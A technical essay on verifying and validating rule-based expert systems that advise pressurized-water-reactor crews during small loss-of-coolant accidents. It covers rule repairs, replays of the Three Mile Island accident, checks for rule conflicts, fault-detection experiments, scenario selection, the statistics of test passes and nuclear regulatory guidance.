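R9 does not recommend reducing injection in this case, even though the pressurizer is full, because pressure is far below 2,000 psi. If the valve were stuck only slightly open and the pumps could inject more than it released, pressure may recover above 2,000 psi with the pressurizer full, and all four of R9's conditions would hold while the leak continued. *EOP-LOCA-2*, an unsigned set of study notes for an operators' exam, describes a similar case in which a leak from the top of the pressurizer meets the criteria for ending injection, the crew reduces the flow, and pressure falls again. The notes are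 a weak source, but the physics is sound. R10 would detect the drop in pressure, so R9 could safely recommend a reduction in such a case as long as the crew did not take it as proof that the leak had stopped.

### Repairing the rules

Based on the two runs, five of the eleven rules should be changed and four new ones added. The limits are Indian Point's where that plant has them, and another plant would need its own.

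| Rule | Change |
|---|---|
| R4 | Before recommending the LOCA procedure, ask the crew to try the block valves |
| R7 | Apply it to each injection pump separately |
| R8 | Require at least one coolant pump to be running |
| R9 | Require injection to be working |
| R10 | During a controlled cooldown, drop the pressure limit and use a margin limit of 52°F up to 400 psi, 36°F up to 800, 23°F up to 1,200 and 19°F above that |
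| R12 (new) | If the leak continues and pressure is too high for the accumulators, recommend a cooldown below 100°F an hour and show when they would start to inject |
| R13 (new) | During the cooldown, if the margin is above the limit for the pumps now running and pressurizer level is above 28%, recommend stopping one injection pump, then waiting for pressure to settle |
| R14 (new) | If the tank is below its switching level and containment water is rising, recommend recirculation; if that water is not rising, warn of a leak outside the containment |
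| R15 (new) | If pressurizer level is rising while pressure falls, recommend closing the block valves as a test |

Each repair can introduce another mistake. R15, for example, would also apply when steam forms at the top of the vessel, and closing the block valves would then achieve nothing.

### Two programs that replayed Three Mile Island

An invented accident can only contain what its inventor thought of. Two research groups instead gave their programs the accident of 1979.

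Hanna and colleagues gave their expert system second-by-second data from the first 8,521 seconds of the accident, in one-minute windows. The data included the commands given by operators and automatic systems. The program applied only 20 general rules to about 146,000 stored facts. At 2 seconds, it recommended opening the blocked auxiliary feedwater valves, which the operators opened after more than eight minutes. At 16 seconds, it recommended closing the relief valve and the block valve in line with it. The operators closed the block valve at 8,521 seconds.

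The program found the stuck valve by treating a command and its effect as separate facts. The record contained a command to close the valve at 11 seconds, but pressure kept falling, so the program concluded that the valve was still open. This inference is weak because the reactor tripped at the same moment, and pressure falls after any trip. A rule that infers a stuck valve within seconds might also do so after harmless trips, but the researchers ran the program only on this accident.

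In one of the paper's own examples, the program wrongly advised opening an auxiliary feedwater valve at 1,201 seconds, though the operators had opened it at 499 seconds. Because a feedwater or condensate pump had tripped and the steam generator's water level was still low, the program had inferred that the valve was closed. The rule checks for an earlier attempt to open the valve, but only within a set period, which may be why it missed this one. A crew would lose little by checking the valve again but would have some reason to doubt the next recommendation.

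The program also inferred that the primary water was boiling, which the crew had not recognized. The earliest example given is at 847 seconds, more than nine minutes after the operators cut back injection. Its rule for this compares pressure with the temperature of water entering the reactor. Indian Point's crews use the temperature at the core exit, where the water is hotter and boils first, so applying the rule to that temperature should give an earlier warning.

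The system was fast enough to keep up with the accident. It processed 142 minutes of the accident in about 30 minutes on a four-processor machine, and produced the first explanations within another five seconds.

Hassberger and Lee instead used rules to propose faults and simulation to test them. Their project started with a loss of feedwater made worse by a stuck-open relief valve, a case like the one at Three Mile Island, according to *Simulation-based expert system for nuclear reactor control and diagnostics. Progress report*. A thesis from the project, *Simulation-based expert system for nuclear-power-plant diagnostics*, describes how the program fits a simulation to the plant using the structure of the Kalman filter, a standard method for correcting a prediction with each new measurement. If the simulated pressure is too high, for instance, the filter might enlarge the simulated leak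 and rerun the simulation. The filter needs only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so engineers could attach it to a simulator they already trust.

Hassberger and Lee used pattern recognition to choose among the fitted simulations. They reported diagnosing data from Three Mile Island, but the project's final report, *Simulation-based expert system for nuclear reactor diagnostics*, describes the test as a simulation of the accident. The difference matters because simulated readings lack the noise and odd failures of real instruments, and they are much easier to match if a similar model produced them.

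## Checking the rules and the software

An engineer could have found many of the defects in the eleven rules by comparing them with the plant's procedures and with each other, without working through an accident. This is verification, which checks that the rules and software are built correctly and match their specification. EPRI's *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications* calls this internal correctness. Validation checks external correctness, which means that the system gives the right output in a realistic environment.

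### Five checks, in order

*Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems* (Hecht, Hecht and colleagues, 1995) defines verification as comparing each stage of development with the one before it. The first check is therefore on the written requirements. Developers often build expert systems as a series of prototypes without writing any requirements. *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, Gilstrap's paper on NASA's methods, argues that verification is then impossible because there is nothing to compare the program with.

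A requirement has to be specific enough to test, and "Warn the crew promptly about the coolant pumps" is too vague. A testable version would require the program to display the advice within ten seconds of the margin falling below its limit, provided injection is flowing, and to name the missing reading if the flow meter has failed. *An effective technique for the software requirements analysis of NPP safety-critical systems* recommends combining human inspection, tracing and formal specification at the requirements stage, because one error there can cause serious faults in the software.

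The second check is on the rule base. Reviewers trace every procedure step to the rules that implement it, to find steps the system leaves out. They then trace every rule back to a step, to find advice that nobody has approved. Tracing Indian Point's procedures this way would have shown at once that the eleven rules contained nothing about cooling down or switching to recirculated water.

Engineers can test the inference engine on tiny rule bases whose answers they have worked out by hand, including cases with missing readings and withdrawn facts. The toy program with the failed flow meter would be a good test of whether the engine reports a condition as unknown instead of false. Several rule bases can share one engine, so careful testing benefits all of them, but engineers need to repeat the tests for each new version of the engine.

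The fourth check covers the interfaces. A tester feeds in a known signal and confirms that the right value reaches the rules, with the right unit and time. This test should reveal any mix-up between gauge and absolute pressure. EOPTS, the procedure tracker for boiling water reactors, has 380 inputs, and a mistake in any one can produce wrong advice from a correct rule. The displays also need testing, because a correct conclusion is useless if it appears next to the wrong pump's name.

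Finally, testers run the integrated program on changing data to see whether it keeps up, withdraws outdated advice and recovers after a computer restarts. Doing this last makes the cause of any wrong advice easier to find, because the parts have already been checked.

### Defects that show without running the program

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines the main defects in formal logic. The table puts them in plain words, with examples based on the rules for the imaginary plant.

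| Defect | Meaning | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rules | The same possible readings lead to incompatible conclusions | One rule permits less injection while another forbids it | The crew receives opposite instructions |
| Redundant rule | Removing it changes no final conclusion | R4 appears twice under different numbers | An engineer later corrects only one copy |
| Subsumed rule | A more general rule already covers it | A copy of R8 with the extra condition "containment radiation is high" | The extra condition has no effect, though its writer thought it did |
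| Circular rules | Conclusions support each other in a loop | "Injection is working" implies "the tank is emptying", which implies "injection is working" | The program loops, or keeps both conclusions after the flow stops |
| Unreachable rule | It can never apply, or nothing uses its conclusion | A rule needs pressure both above 2,000 psi and below 1,750 psi | The crew never sees the advice |
| Missing rule | Some possible readings lead to no conclusion | No margin limit applies when the containment pressure gauge has failed | The screen stays blank |

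The last example is a real gap in the rules. R8, R9 and R10 all need a margin limit, but without the containment pressure the program can't choose between 17°F and 59°F. For R9, which recommends less injection, the cautious choice is 59°F. The cautious choice for R8 is less obvious, because the higher limit could wrongly stop the coolant pumps during a tube break. A checking program can find this gap, but an engineer has to decide what the rules should do when the pressure is missing.

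A typing mistake can produce several of these defects at once. If R6 concludes that "injection is wroking", no other rule uses that conclusion, and R8 can never apply because it requires "injection is working". The code still runs, but the crew gets no advice to stop the pumps.

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh treat such anomalies as symptoms that may or may not come from an error. Some designers deliberately write both a specific rule and a general one that covers it, so that the general rule can serve as a default. In other cases the redundancy is a sign of a different mistake. The copy of R8 with the radiation condition may exist because its writer meant to recommend something else when radiation is high. If so, deleting it would remove the redundancy but also the evidence that a rule is missing.

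Stanford's Rule Checker Program of 1982 was the first program to look for these defects automatically. It compared rules in pairs, which takes little computation even for a large system. A system with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 180,300 for the 601 rules of EOPTS. But pairwise comparison misses any defect that depends on a chain of rules. KB-Reducer, which AT&T Bell Laboratories developed in 1987, works out every minimal combination of inputs that leads to each conclusion. If one permissible set of inputs leads to two incompatible conclusions, the rules conflict, however long the chains are.

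Someone still has to define "incompatible". A program can tell from their form that "injection is working" and "injection is not working" are opposites, but not that "reduce injection" and "restore full injection" conflict. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* describes EVA, a Lockheed tool in which experts declare such pairs in advance, so it misses any conflict they forget to declare.

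### A contradiction about injection

Suppose an engineer remembers the relief valve that stuck slightly open. In that case R9 could recommend less injection while the leak continued, which looks dangerous, so the engineer adds a rule:

- R9 (in brief): IF injection is working AND pressure, margin, pressurizer level and heat removal are all satisfactory, THEN recommend reducing injection.
- R16: IF a leak is open, THEN forbid reducing injection.

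Suppose a plant is at a steady 2,100 psi with a margin of 60°F, a pressurizer level of 90%, a working steam generator and normal injection flow, and its relief tank is heating up. All of R9's conditions hold. R5 also applies, because pressure is below 2,300 psi and the tank is getting hotter. The program therefore flags a possible open relief valve, which makes R16 apply. The screen then shows both advice to reduce injection and a warning against reducing it.

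The two rules share no condition, so a simple checker would miss the conflict. Lockheed's earlier tool, CHECK, reported a conflict only when two rules had the same conditions and opposite conclusions. Finding this conflict requires tracing R16 back through R5 to the relief tank.

The obvious repair is to give R16 priority, since too much injection is usually safer than too little. But in the worked accident with a hole in the cold leg, the leak never closes, and the crew rightly stops one pump after 2 hours and 50 minutes. A permanent ban would empty the storage tank 100 minutes sooner. The prohibition is too broad, so it is the rule to change:

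- R16 (repaired): IF a leak is open AND neither R9 nor R13 is true, THEN recommend keeping injection at its present flow.

R13 is the rule for stopping one pump during a cooldown. The repaired R16 cannot apply at the same time as either of them, because it requires both to be false or unknown. It also covers cases where a missing reading leaves the crew unsure whether a reduction is safe. R9's advice should carry a note that the leak is still open, and R10 must stay active in case pressure drops again.

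The earlier repairs contain a second, less obvious conflict. In their original form, R9 and R10 could never both fire if they used the same readings. Any one of low pressure, low margin or low pressurizer level triggers R10, and each contradicts one of R9's conditions.

The repair to R10 invalidated the proof because, during a controlled cooldown, R10 now uses a margin limit of 19°F at pressures above 1,200 psi, while R9 still uses 17°F. At 2,050 psi with a margin of 18°F, a crew that had already reduced injection could receive advice both to reduce it further and to restore it. The plant is very unlikely to be that hot at that pressure during a cooldown, so no realistic test would reveal the conflict. Setting R9's limit above R10's at every pressure removes the conflict and also prevents the advice from flipping back and forth. After any change to a rule, engineers need to repeat the checks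 on every rule that shares its readings or conclusions.

### Why trying every combination fails

If each of *p* facts can take *m* values, there are *m^p* possible states. For 20 yes-or-no facts, that gives

2^20 = 1,048,576

A computer can run a million states quickly, but someone has to decide what the right advice would be in each. An engineer who spent one minute on each state would need more than eight years of full-time work. If each fact can be unknown as well as true or false, the total rises to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, without counting the different orders in which readings can change.

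Partitioning reduces the work by splitting the rule base into parts that depend on different facts. If the 20 facts fall into four separate groups of five, each group has 32 states, for a total of 128. If each group passes one yes-or-no conclusion to a final set of rules, that set adds 16 more. Checking all 144 states takes a few hours.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995) teaches this method and how to prove that the parts are consistent. Its developers tried the procedures by hand, with a computer for the heavy mathematics, on a road-maintenance system with 327 rules and 20 input variables. They found programming errors that the system's own developers and users didn't know about. This is encouraging for a nuclear rule base of similar size, although the handbook doesn't report how many errors the method missed.

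Emergency rules are harder to split because they share many readings. Primary pressure appears in R1, R5, R9 and R10, and the margin, which depends on pressure, appears in three rules. Grouping rules by what they conclude may not help either. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same variable.

Formal checking avoids listing the states. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions and inequalities, can look for readings that make both R9 and R10 true. It either returns an example, such as the 18°F margin, or proves that none exists. Answer set programming, which Hanna and colleagues used to replay the Three Mile Island accident, can do the same kind of search.

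A solver's proof applies to the rules as written in the solver's notation. It can establish that two pieces of advice never conflict, that every declared combination of readings produces some output, or that the program never recommends stopping the last injection pump without a makeup pump running. It cannot establish that 17°F is the right limit or that a gauge is reading correctly, and it cannot reveal a safety requirement that nobody wrote down.

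Developers rarely used proofs to check early expert systems. Preece's survey of North American work lists four attempts to adapt verification techniques from ordinary software to rule-based programs. Only IBM's had succeeded on an industrial scale, while the others had worked on toy systems. Solvers and computers have since improved so much that the size of a rule base like that of EOPTS is no longer much of an obstacle, but writing a complete and correct specification is still difficult.

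Language models are starting to supply some of the rules. Engineers could run a checker on the structured output of a system such as SOPRAG to find gaps and conflicts before they review it themselves. A model could also translate procedure steps into a solver's notation, which is slow work for people. However, if the model dropped the word "not" from a step, the solver could prove the resulting rule consistent even though it no longer matched the procedure.

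### The joint guidelines of 1995

The NRC and EPRI jointly funded a project to decide how much checking a nuclear expert system needs. *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316) presented the results in several volumes in 1995.

The user of the manual answers three questions about the system:

1. **How strict must the checks be?** The answer is one of three classes, based on the system's complexity and the integrity it needs. Class 1 is the strictest.
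2. **What stage has development reached?** The stages are requirements, design and implementation.
3. **Which part is next?** It may be the rule base, the inference engine or another reusable part, conventional software, or the system as a whole.

The answers lead to one of 16 packages of methods. According to the NRC's volume on their rationale, each package lists the methods in the order to apply them, what each one assures, how far to take it and what qualifications the team needs. It also sets criteria for accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the system. Detailed instructions cover 11 of the methods.

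For a small-LOCA adviser with a finished rule base, the hard part is choosing the class. Treating R8 and its supporting rules as Class 1 seems safer than Class 2, because a crew with two minutes to stop the coolant pumps has little time to question the advice. The project's own engineers put existing safety parameter displays, which show operators the state of the plant, in Class 2, and one could argue for the same class here because the crew makes the decisions.

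EPRI's edition of the manual lists 153 verification and validation techniques for conventional software. Each covers 2 to 52 types of defect, and 21 to 50 techniques cover each type. The project showed that these techniques apply to every part of an expert system except the rule base, which needs its own tools. That left open whether such tools help people find faults.

### How well people find the faults

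Volume 4 of the guidelines reports an experiment designed to answer this question. According to EPRI, it was the first known behavioural experiment on any verification and validation activity. It lasted three days and had 20 participants from three nuclear utilities, an NRC training center, the University of Maryland and two engineering contractors (EG&G Idaho and SAIC, which ran the project).

Ten participants worked on each of two real systems, which Mirsky, Hayes and Miller describe in *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*. One helped crews at boiling water reactors choose and follow emergency procedures, and was evidently an early version of EOPTS. The other monitored the critical safety functions of PWRs for the NRC's emergency operations center.

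The researchers planted faults in both rule bases. All participants learned four methods and applied them in sequence. According to the NRC's summary, some methods involved grouping the requirements or tracing them to the rules, and others involved inspecting the rules directly. On each system, half of the participants worked by hand and the other half also had the output of a checking tool, which made four groups of five with similar experience.

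Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faults found with a tool, compared with working by hand | Almost twice as many |
| Time taken with a tool | 18% less |
| False alarms with a tool | Half as many |
| Planted faults found with VERITE, a real tool | 59% |
| Planted faults found with MetaCheck, a simulated tool | 69% |

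Judging by these figures, people working by hand found only about a third of the faults. That is a poor result for nuclear and software specialists using what the project considered the best manual methods, and a strong argument against relying on inspection alone. Reviewers using the tools also worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, so they did not find the extra faults simply by flagging more rules.

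The 69% needs some caution because MetaCheck did not exist as a working program. The researchers simulated its output using extra engineering information about the two systems, so its score shows what a better tool might achieve. The groups were also small, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Even if the figure is accurate, finding 69% of the faults in a rule base with 30 would leave about nine.

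Other experiments suggest that combining methods finds more faults. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, planted about 25 faults in each of three copies of a 207-rule program for managing satellite batteries. The faults included typing errors, wrong numbers, missing conditions and deleted rules. In every copy, a consistency checker found at least 35% of them, while a completeness checker and a tool that generated test cases each found at least 27%. Together the three tools found at least 61%. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so dropping any of the three would have left more faults undetected.

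The test somewhat favored the tools because the researchers used the correct version of the program, which developers of a new system would not have, to tell real symptoms from harmless anomalies.

Static checking performed much worse in a University of Minnesota study that Preece also reviews. On a 41-rule system, a simple checker found between 19% and 38% of the planted faults, depending on the stage at which they entered, while manual testing found between 54% and 92%. But the checker compared rules only in pairs, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively, unlike a system with 380 inputs. The results are compatible with those of the nuclear experiment if the better tools used there explain the difference. No experiment has directly compared good static tools with testing on a nuclear rule base.

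### Verifying EOPTS

*Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)* describes checks on a working version of the system, covering both the rule base and the kernel, the program that runs the rules. EPRI's engineers checked it in more detail than most developers of the period attempted. They first surveyed the relevant documents to decide what verification should include, then set up testing tools, worked out a detailed method and applied it.

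The checks found problems in both the rule base and the kernel, so a review of the rules alone would have missed those in the kernel. The report describes how the team resolved the problems and calls for testing over a wide variety of emergencies and operator actions.

Each plant needs its own check because its limits, valves and instrument labels differ from the generic version's. Mirsky and colleagues describe the Kuosheng version as plant-specific, verified and validated. A rule that passed every check in the generic version could still fail there if someone connected it to the wrong gauge.

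### When the procedure is wrong

Reviewers can check a rule against its source to see whether the two match. Suppose the approved procedure calls for restoring injection when pressure falls below 1,750 psi, but the programmer types 1,570. A logic checker probably won't flag the error, because the rule is still consistent with the others. A reviewer who compares the number with the procedure will find it.

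Some departures are deliberate. R6, for example, is stricter than the Westinghouse guidelines because it does not accept a breaker light as evidence of injection. Tracing would correctly flag this difference. The designer should then record the reason for it and have the people responsible for the procedure approve the stricter rule. Otherwise, the expert system and the written procedure could give the crew different answers in an emergency.

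A rule that accurately copies a wrong procedure will still pass verification. A program that followed the NRC's short-lived order to keep a coolant pump running could have passed with no contradictions, no gaps and every rule traced to an official document. Running the same rules on a second computer would not have helped because, as Hecht and colleagues explain, a design fault produces the same wrong result whenever the same inputs occur.

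Finding a mistake in the procedure itself requires new safety analysis, experience from real plants, or tests against accidents whose safe outcome engineers have worked out independently of the procedure. A reviewer who suspects a mistake during verification should report it to the procedure's owner and leave the rule unchanged until the owner decides. If the procedure changes, the source records show which rules to revise, and reviewers then have to repeat the checks for conflicts and gaps, starting from the revised rules.

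## Validation with accident scenarios and acceptance by regulators

Validation tests the finished system on accident scenarios to find harmful advice that comparing the rules with their source documents cannot reveal. The first step is to choose which scenarios to run and how many.

### Six kinds of scenario

For a later volume of the joint guidelines, contractors for the NRC and EPRI asked how the nuclear industry chose scenarios for validating software. They contacted 11 organizations and reviewed 29 documents, which gave them 39 cases of software validation. They found no standard, regulation or guideline on the number or type of scenarios. The cases used from 2 to 3,860 scenarios, though most used about 10 to 70. Usually a subject expert picked the scenarios and someone else accepted the results.

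The contractors sorted the scenarios into six types. For new software, they ranked the first five by how closely each represents a real plant, in the order shown here. The examples apply the types to a small-LOCA adviser.

| Type | Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLANT | Measurements from an operating plant | The record of Three Mile Island | Instruments fail, records have gaps, and most data cover normal operation |
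| TEST | Measurements from an experimental facility | A small break with no high-pressure injection | The facility is smaller than a plant |
| BASICS | A textbook calculation | A 40 kg/s leak against 25 kg/s of injection must lose 15 kg/s | Too simple to match a whole accident |
| CODE | Results from software that engineers already trust | A simulated three-inch hole in a cold leg | The trusted software may be wrong |
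| LICENSING | Accidents that regulators require or recommend | The small break in a plant's safety case | The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic |
| REGRESSION | Earlier scenarios, rerun after a change | The worked accident, after the repairs to R8 and R10 | Says little about new functions |

For modified software, REGRESSION moves to first place. LICENSING is last in both rankings, but the contractors still required every applicable licensing scenario. The surveyed organizations also used LICENSING more than any other type, at a third of all uses.

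The ranking suits an adviser less well than it suits most of the software in the survey. Much of that software calculates how a plant behaves, so engineers can compare its output directly with measurements. An adviser recommends actions, and recorded data do not change in response. In Hanna and colleagues' replay of Three Mile Island, the recorded leak continued long after their program had recommended closing the block valve. Recorded data can therefore test a diagnosis and the first piece of advice, but testing later advice requires a simulator, in which closing the valve stops the leak.

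The contractors preferred to judge software that implements procedures by comparing its output with the written procedure. The procedure itself may be wrong, so engineers also need a separate definition of a safe outcome, such as the core staying covered and the subcooling margin recovering.

### The trial on two systems

The contractors tried their selection method on the two unnamed systems from the project's experiment on finding faults. System A is the procedure aid for boiling water reactors, and Kuosheng installed a version of it. System B is the safety-function monitor for PWRs. The method required at least 12 to 20 scenarios for each system.

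System A received 16 scenarios. Six were real events, such as a loss of outside power at Vermont Yankee and a partial failure to shut down the reactor at Browns Ferry. The other ten were licensing accidents. System B received 26 scenarios: eight real events, six BASICS scenarios (one for each safety function) and 12 licensing accidents. The contractors exceeded the range to illustrate three types of scenario.

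Good plant data were hard to find. In 1991 the NRC received about 1,900 event reports from plants but sent special teams to investigate only 16 events. Those teams' reports are among the few with enough detail to reconstruct an event.

Neither list includes a small break in a primary pipe, so a small-LOCA adviser could pass all 26 scenarios without being tested on one. System B's list comes closest. It includes a stuck-open relief valve, a broken steam generator tube and an unneeded start of safety injection, but its only primary pipe break is the complete severing of a main pipe. Neither list includes Three Mile Island or names a false instrument reading as the challenge.

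The trial covered only the selection of scenarios, without running them. The contractors judged the method effective but said an experienced nuclear engineer had to make the final selection. This is a serious reservation because the final selection left out the small break.

Another proposal was to generate scenarios from the rule base itself. A program would follow a chain of rules and describe the plant's condition and the resulting advice at each step. An expert would then judge whether the advice made sense, without needing a simulator. The program could also add or remove a condition in a rule to see whether the expert noticed that the original was too broad or too narrow. Nobody had tried this when the proposal was published in 1995. It looks like an easy way to review many rules, but every scenario would start from an existing rule, so the method could not produce an accident that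 the rules leave out.

### A scenario matrix for a small LOCA

A designer can find the gaps in a set of scenarios by listing what might vary from one leak to another. For the imaginary PWR, a short list would be:

- **Size:** a hole 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 inches across
- **Place:** cold leg, hot leg, surge line or top of the pressurizer
- **Equipment:** all working, one injection pump failed, all high-pressure injection failed, or outside power lost
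- **Sensors:** all working, injection flow meter dead, containment pressure missing, two pressure gauges wrong by the same amount, or relief valve position wrong

These conditions can be combined in 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 320 ways. Most failures probably depend on only one or two conditions, and 20 well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair. For example, at least one run would combine a hot-leg leak with a dead flow meter. Those 20 runs would miss many failures that depend on three conditions, and none would include two kinds of sensor failure together. Engineers have to add such cases by hand, along with accidents that look like a small LOCA and conditions that the rules do not cover.

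The matrix below shows some of the runs, using the repaired rules.

| Accident | Failed equipment | Failed sensors | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-inch hole, cold leg | One injection pump | None | Report the failed pump; advise stopping the coolant pumps; during the cooldown, let the crew stop an injection pump without reversing the advice |
| 3-inch hole, cold leg | None | Injection flow meter | Ask the crew to check the flow on another instrument |
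| 2-inch hole, hot leg | All high-pressure injection | None | Leave the coolant pumps running and recommend an early cooldown |
| 1-inch hole, surge line | Outside power | None | Give no advice to stop coolant pumps that have already stopped |
| 2-inch hole, cold leg | None | Two of three pressure gauges read high | Show the third gauge as evidence against the calculated margin |
| Relief valve stuck open | None | Position sensor shows it closed | Use the relief tank's readings and recommend the block valve |
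| Relief valve stuck open | None | Position sensor and relief tank instruments | Warn that a relief valve may be open and suggest closing the block valves as a test |
| Broken steam generator tube | None | None | Recommend the tube procedure and leave the coolant pumps running |
| Steam-line break inside the containment | None | None | Recommend the steam-line procedure, despite the water in the sump |
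| Safety injection starts with no leak | None | None | Recommend reducing injection once R9's conditions hold |
| Leak while the plant is shut down and partly cooled | None | None | Display that the rules do not cover this condition and refer the crew to the plant's procedures |

Even after their repairs, the rules would fail the last run because none of them checks whether the reactor was at power when the leak began. R7, which checks for missing injection, applies only after a safety injection signal. During a normal shutdown, crews block the automatic low-pressure signal to keep the falling pressure from starting the pumps, so R7 might never apply.

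Someone who did not write the rules should set the pass criteria before the first run. For the coolant pumps, the system might pass if its advice to stop them meets the ten-second requirement and never appears in the tube-break run. The contractors use looser criteria, accepting reasonably close agreement with the source of the data and conditionally accepting larger differences if engineers can explain them. That is reasonable for a calculated pressure, which is never exactly right, but less reasonable for advice to stop the coolant pumps in the wrong accident, which is a failure even if engineers can explain it.

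### What a clean pass proves

Suppose a program fails in a fraction *p* of accidents, and testers draw *n* accidents at random. The probability that it passes every test is

(1 − p)^n

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some value of *p*, testers need enough passes that a program with that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving them:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

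To show with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below 1%, testers must run 299 tests without a failure. For a rate of 0.1%, they need 2,995 tests, also without a failure. If the program fails once, they need 473 tests in total to support the 1% claim.

The formula supports only modest claims when applied to the lists for Systems A and B. Sixteen passes without a failure would support a failure rate below about 17%, and 26 would support one below 11%. Running 2,995 tests on the program alone is feasible today. If each accident lasted six hours and the simulator ran in real time, 100 computers would finish in about a week. Judging the advice would take longer, unless the pass criteria were precise enough for a computer to apply.

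Even the modest figures do not hold for these lists, because nobody drew the scenarios at random. The formula assumes that each test is an independent draw from the accidents that the system will face in use, in the same proportions. Choosing difficult cases probably makes the program look worse than it would in use, while choosing cases it was designed to handle makes it look better. Correcting for either bias requires knowing how the engineer chose the cases.

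True random sampling is also difficult because commercial plants have had few small LOCAs. Engineers can use probabilistic risk analysis to estimate how often leaks of each size occur and how often each pump fails. They have much less evidence about how often false readings occur, which may be the most important factor. If their estimates are wrong, the 299 tests support a claim about a different mix of accidents from the one plants would face.

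Hand-picked scenarios are better than random ones at finding rare failures. If a program gives dangerous advice whenever two pressure gauges fail in the same direction, and this happens in one accident out of 2,000, a set of 299 random tests would miss the defect 86% of the time, while one deliberate test would find it. Passing that test shows that the program handles that case, and perhaps others that use the same rules in the same way, but it does not measure the program's failure rate. A sensible validation would therefore use both methods and report their results separately.

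The count of passed tests also has to restart after a repair. If the program fails test 200 and an engineer corrects the rule, the 199 earlier passes were for a different program. Rerunning the same 200 tests is a good regression check, but the engineer has now seen them, so a new claim about the failure rate needs new random accident scenarios.

### Safety class and independence

The evidence a regulator expects depends on what the system does for safety. IEC 61226, an international standard, sorts a plant's instrumentation and control functions into three categories. Category A functions have the main role in controlling an accident, such as tripping the reactor or starting safety injection. Category B functions support them, and category C functions contribute indirectly. IEC 60880 sets software requirements for category A, and IEC 62138 sets less demanding ones for B and C. In the United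 States, IEEE 603 gives the criteria for safety systems, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for the digital computers in them.

An adviser probably belongs in category B or C if the crew can manage the accident with the control panels and paper procedures alone. Its category could rise if the plant's safety analysis relied on it, for instance by assuming that the crew stops the coolant pumps within two minutes because the screen prompts them.

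*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), divides AI systems into four regions according to how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. In region three, a failure could be serious, but people can check the output before anyone acts on it. In region four, they may not be able to check it in time. A small-LOCA adviser seems to belong in region three because the crew makes the decision, but its advice is effectively in region four if the crew has two minutes to stop the coolant pumps and needs three to check the margin and the injection flow.

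Whatever its safety category, the adviser must not be able to interfere with the protection systems, which trip the reactor and start safety injection. IEEE 603 requires safety systems to be independent of other equipment, so that a fault elsewhere cannot disable them. The adviser should receive plant data over an electrically isolated, one-way connection and have no means of sending commands. Testers can cut its power, corrupt its data and flood its network connection with traffic, then confirm each time that the protection systems still work.

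An adviser and a control panel can be separate equipment, like COMPRO and the conventional panels at Beznau, and still rely on the same measurements. At least one validation run should therefore send the same false reading to both.

### Validation with full crews

Tests of the program alone leave out the operators, who must understand its advice and may have to reject it. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), the third revision of NUREG-0711, sets out how the NRC reviews a plant's design for the people who operate it. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) describes NUREG-0711 as guidance for large light-water reactors, which include today's commercial PWRs.

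NUREG-0711 includes a test called integrated system validation, in which crews representative of the plant's future operators respond to accidents on a realistic simulator, using the finished displays and procedures with the planned staffing. The testers set the pass criteria beforehand and choose scenarios that cover a sample of plant conditions, crew tasks and circumstances that make mistakes more likely. For an expert system that advises operators, the sessions should include a small LOCA without complications, a different event with similar symptoms, a false instrument reading, a screen that goes blank halfway through a procedure, and a wrong recommendation from the system.

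Before the crews arrive, reviewers can check the displays against the NRC's updated *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), which cover computer-based procedures, automation, and displays and instruments that have partly failed. Two standards deal specifically with computerized procedures: IEEE 1786, a human factors guide, and IEC 62646, on their use in control rooms. IEEE 1786 distinguishes systems that only display a procedure from those that also check plant data against its steps and those that can operate equipment. EOPTS and COMPRO both check plant data. A program like REACTOR, which looks for another way to cool the core when equipment fails, probably falls outside both standards, because its advice may not come from an approved procedure.

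Crew sessions cannot provide as many runs as the formula requires. If six crews each completed ten scenarios without a failure, the 60 runs would support a failure rate below about 5%, and only if they were random and independent. They would be neither, since a crew that has caught one false reading will be looking for the next. Crew sessions are still worth running because they can reveal problems that tests of the program alone would not, such as a supervisor misreading a warning. Determining whether crews do better with an adviser than without one requires a separate, controlled comparison.

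The NRC has more flexible arrangements for new types of reactor, some of which may need few or no operators on site. Under the 2026 guidance, its reviewers focus on the human actions that matter most for safety and are hardest to carry out reliably. Some requirements come directly from the lessons of Three Mile Island, where the relief valve's light in 1979 showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. Under the new licensing rules, known as Part 53, a plant must directly indicate the status of equipment that bears on its ability to perform a safety function.

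### What regulators accept now

The joint guidelines appeared in 1995. After a meeting the next year, the IAEA reported that nobody had fully developed a reliable way to verify and validate expert systems. Regulators have since turned most of their attention to machine-learning programs.

In their joint paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC define AI as technologies that can learn from data or experience. They class systems that follow preset rules, such as the reactor protection system, as automation. By this definition the rules for the imaginary PWR are not AI, although engineers in the 1980s and 1990s called such programs AI. The definition does include a neural network that classifies accidents and a language model that only puts the rules' conclusions into sentences.

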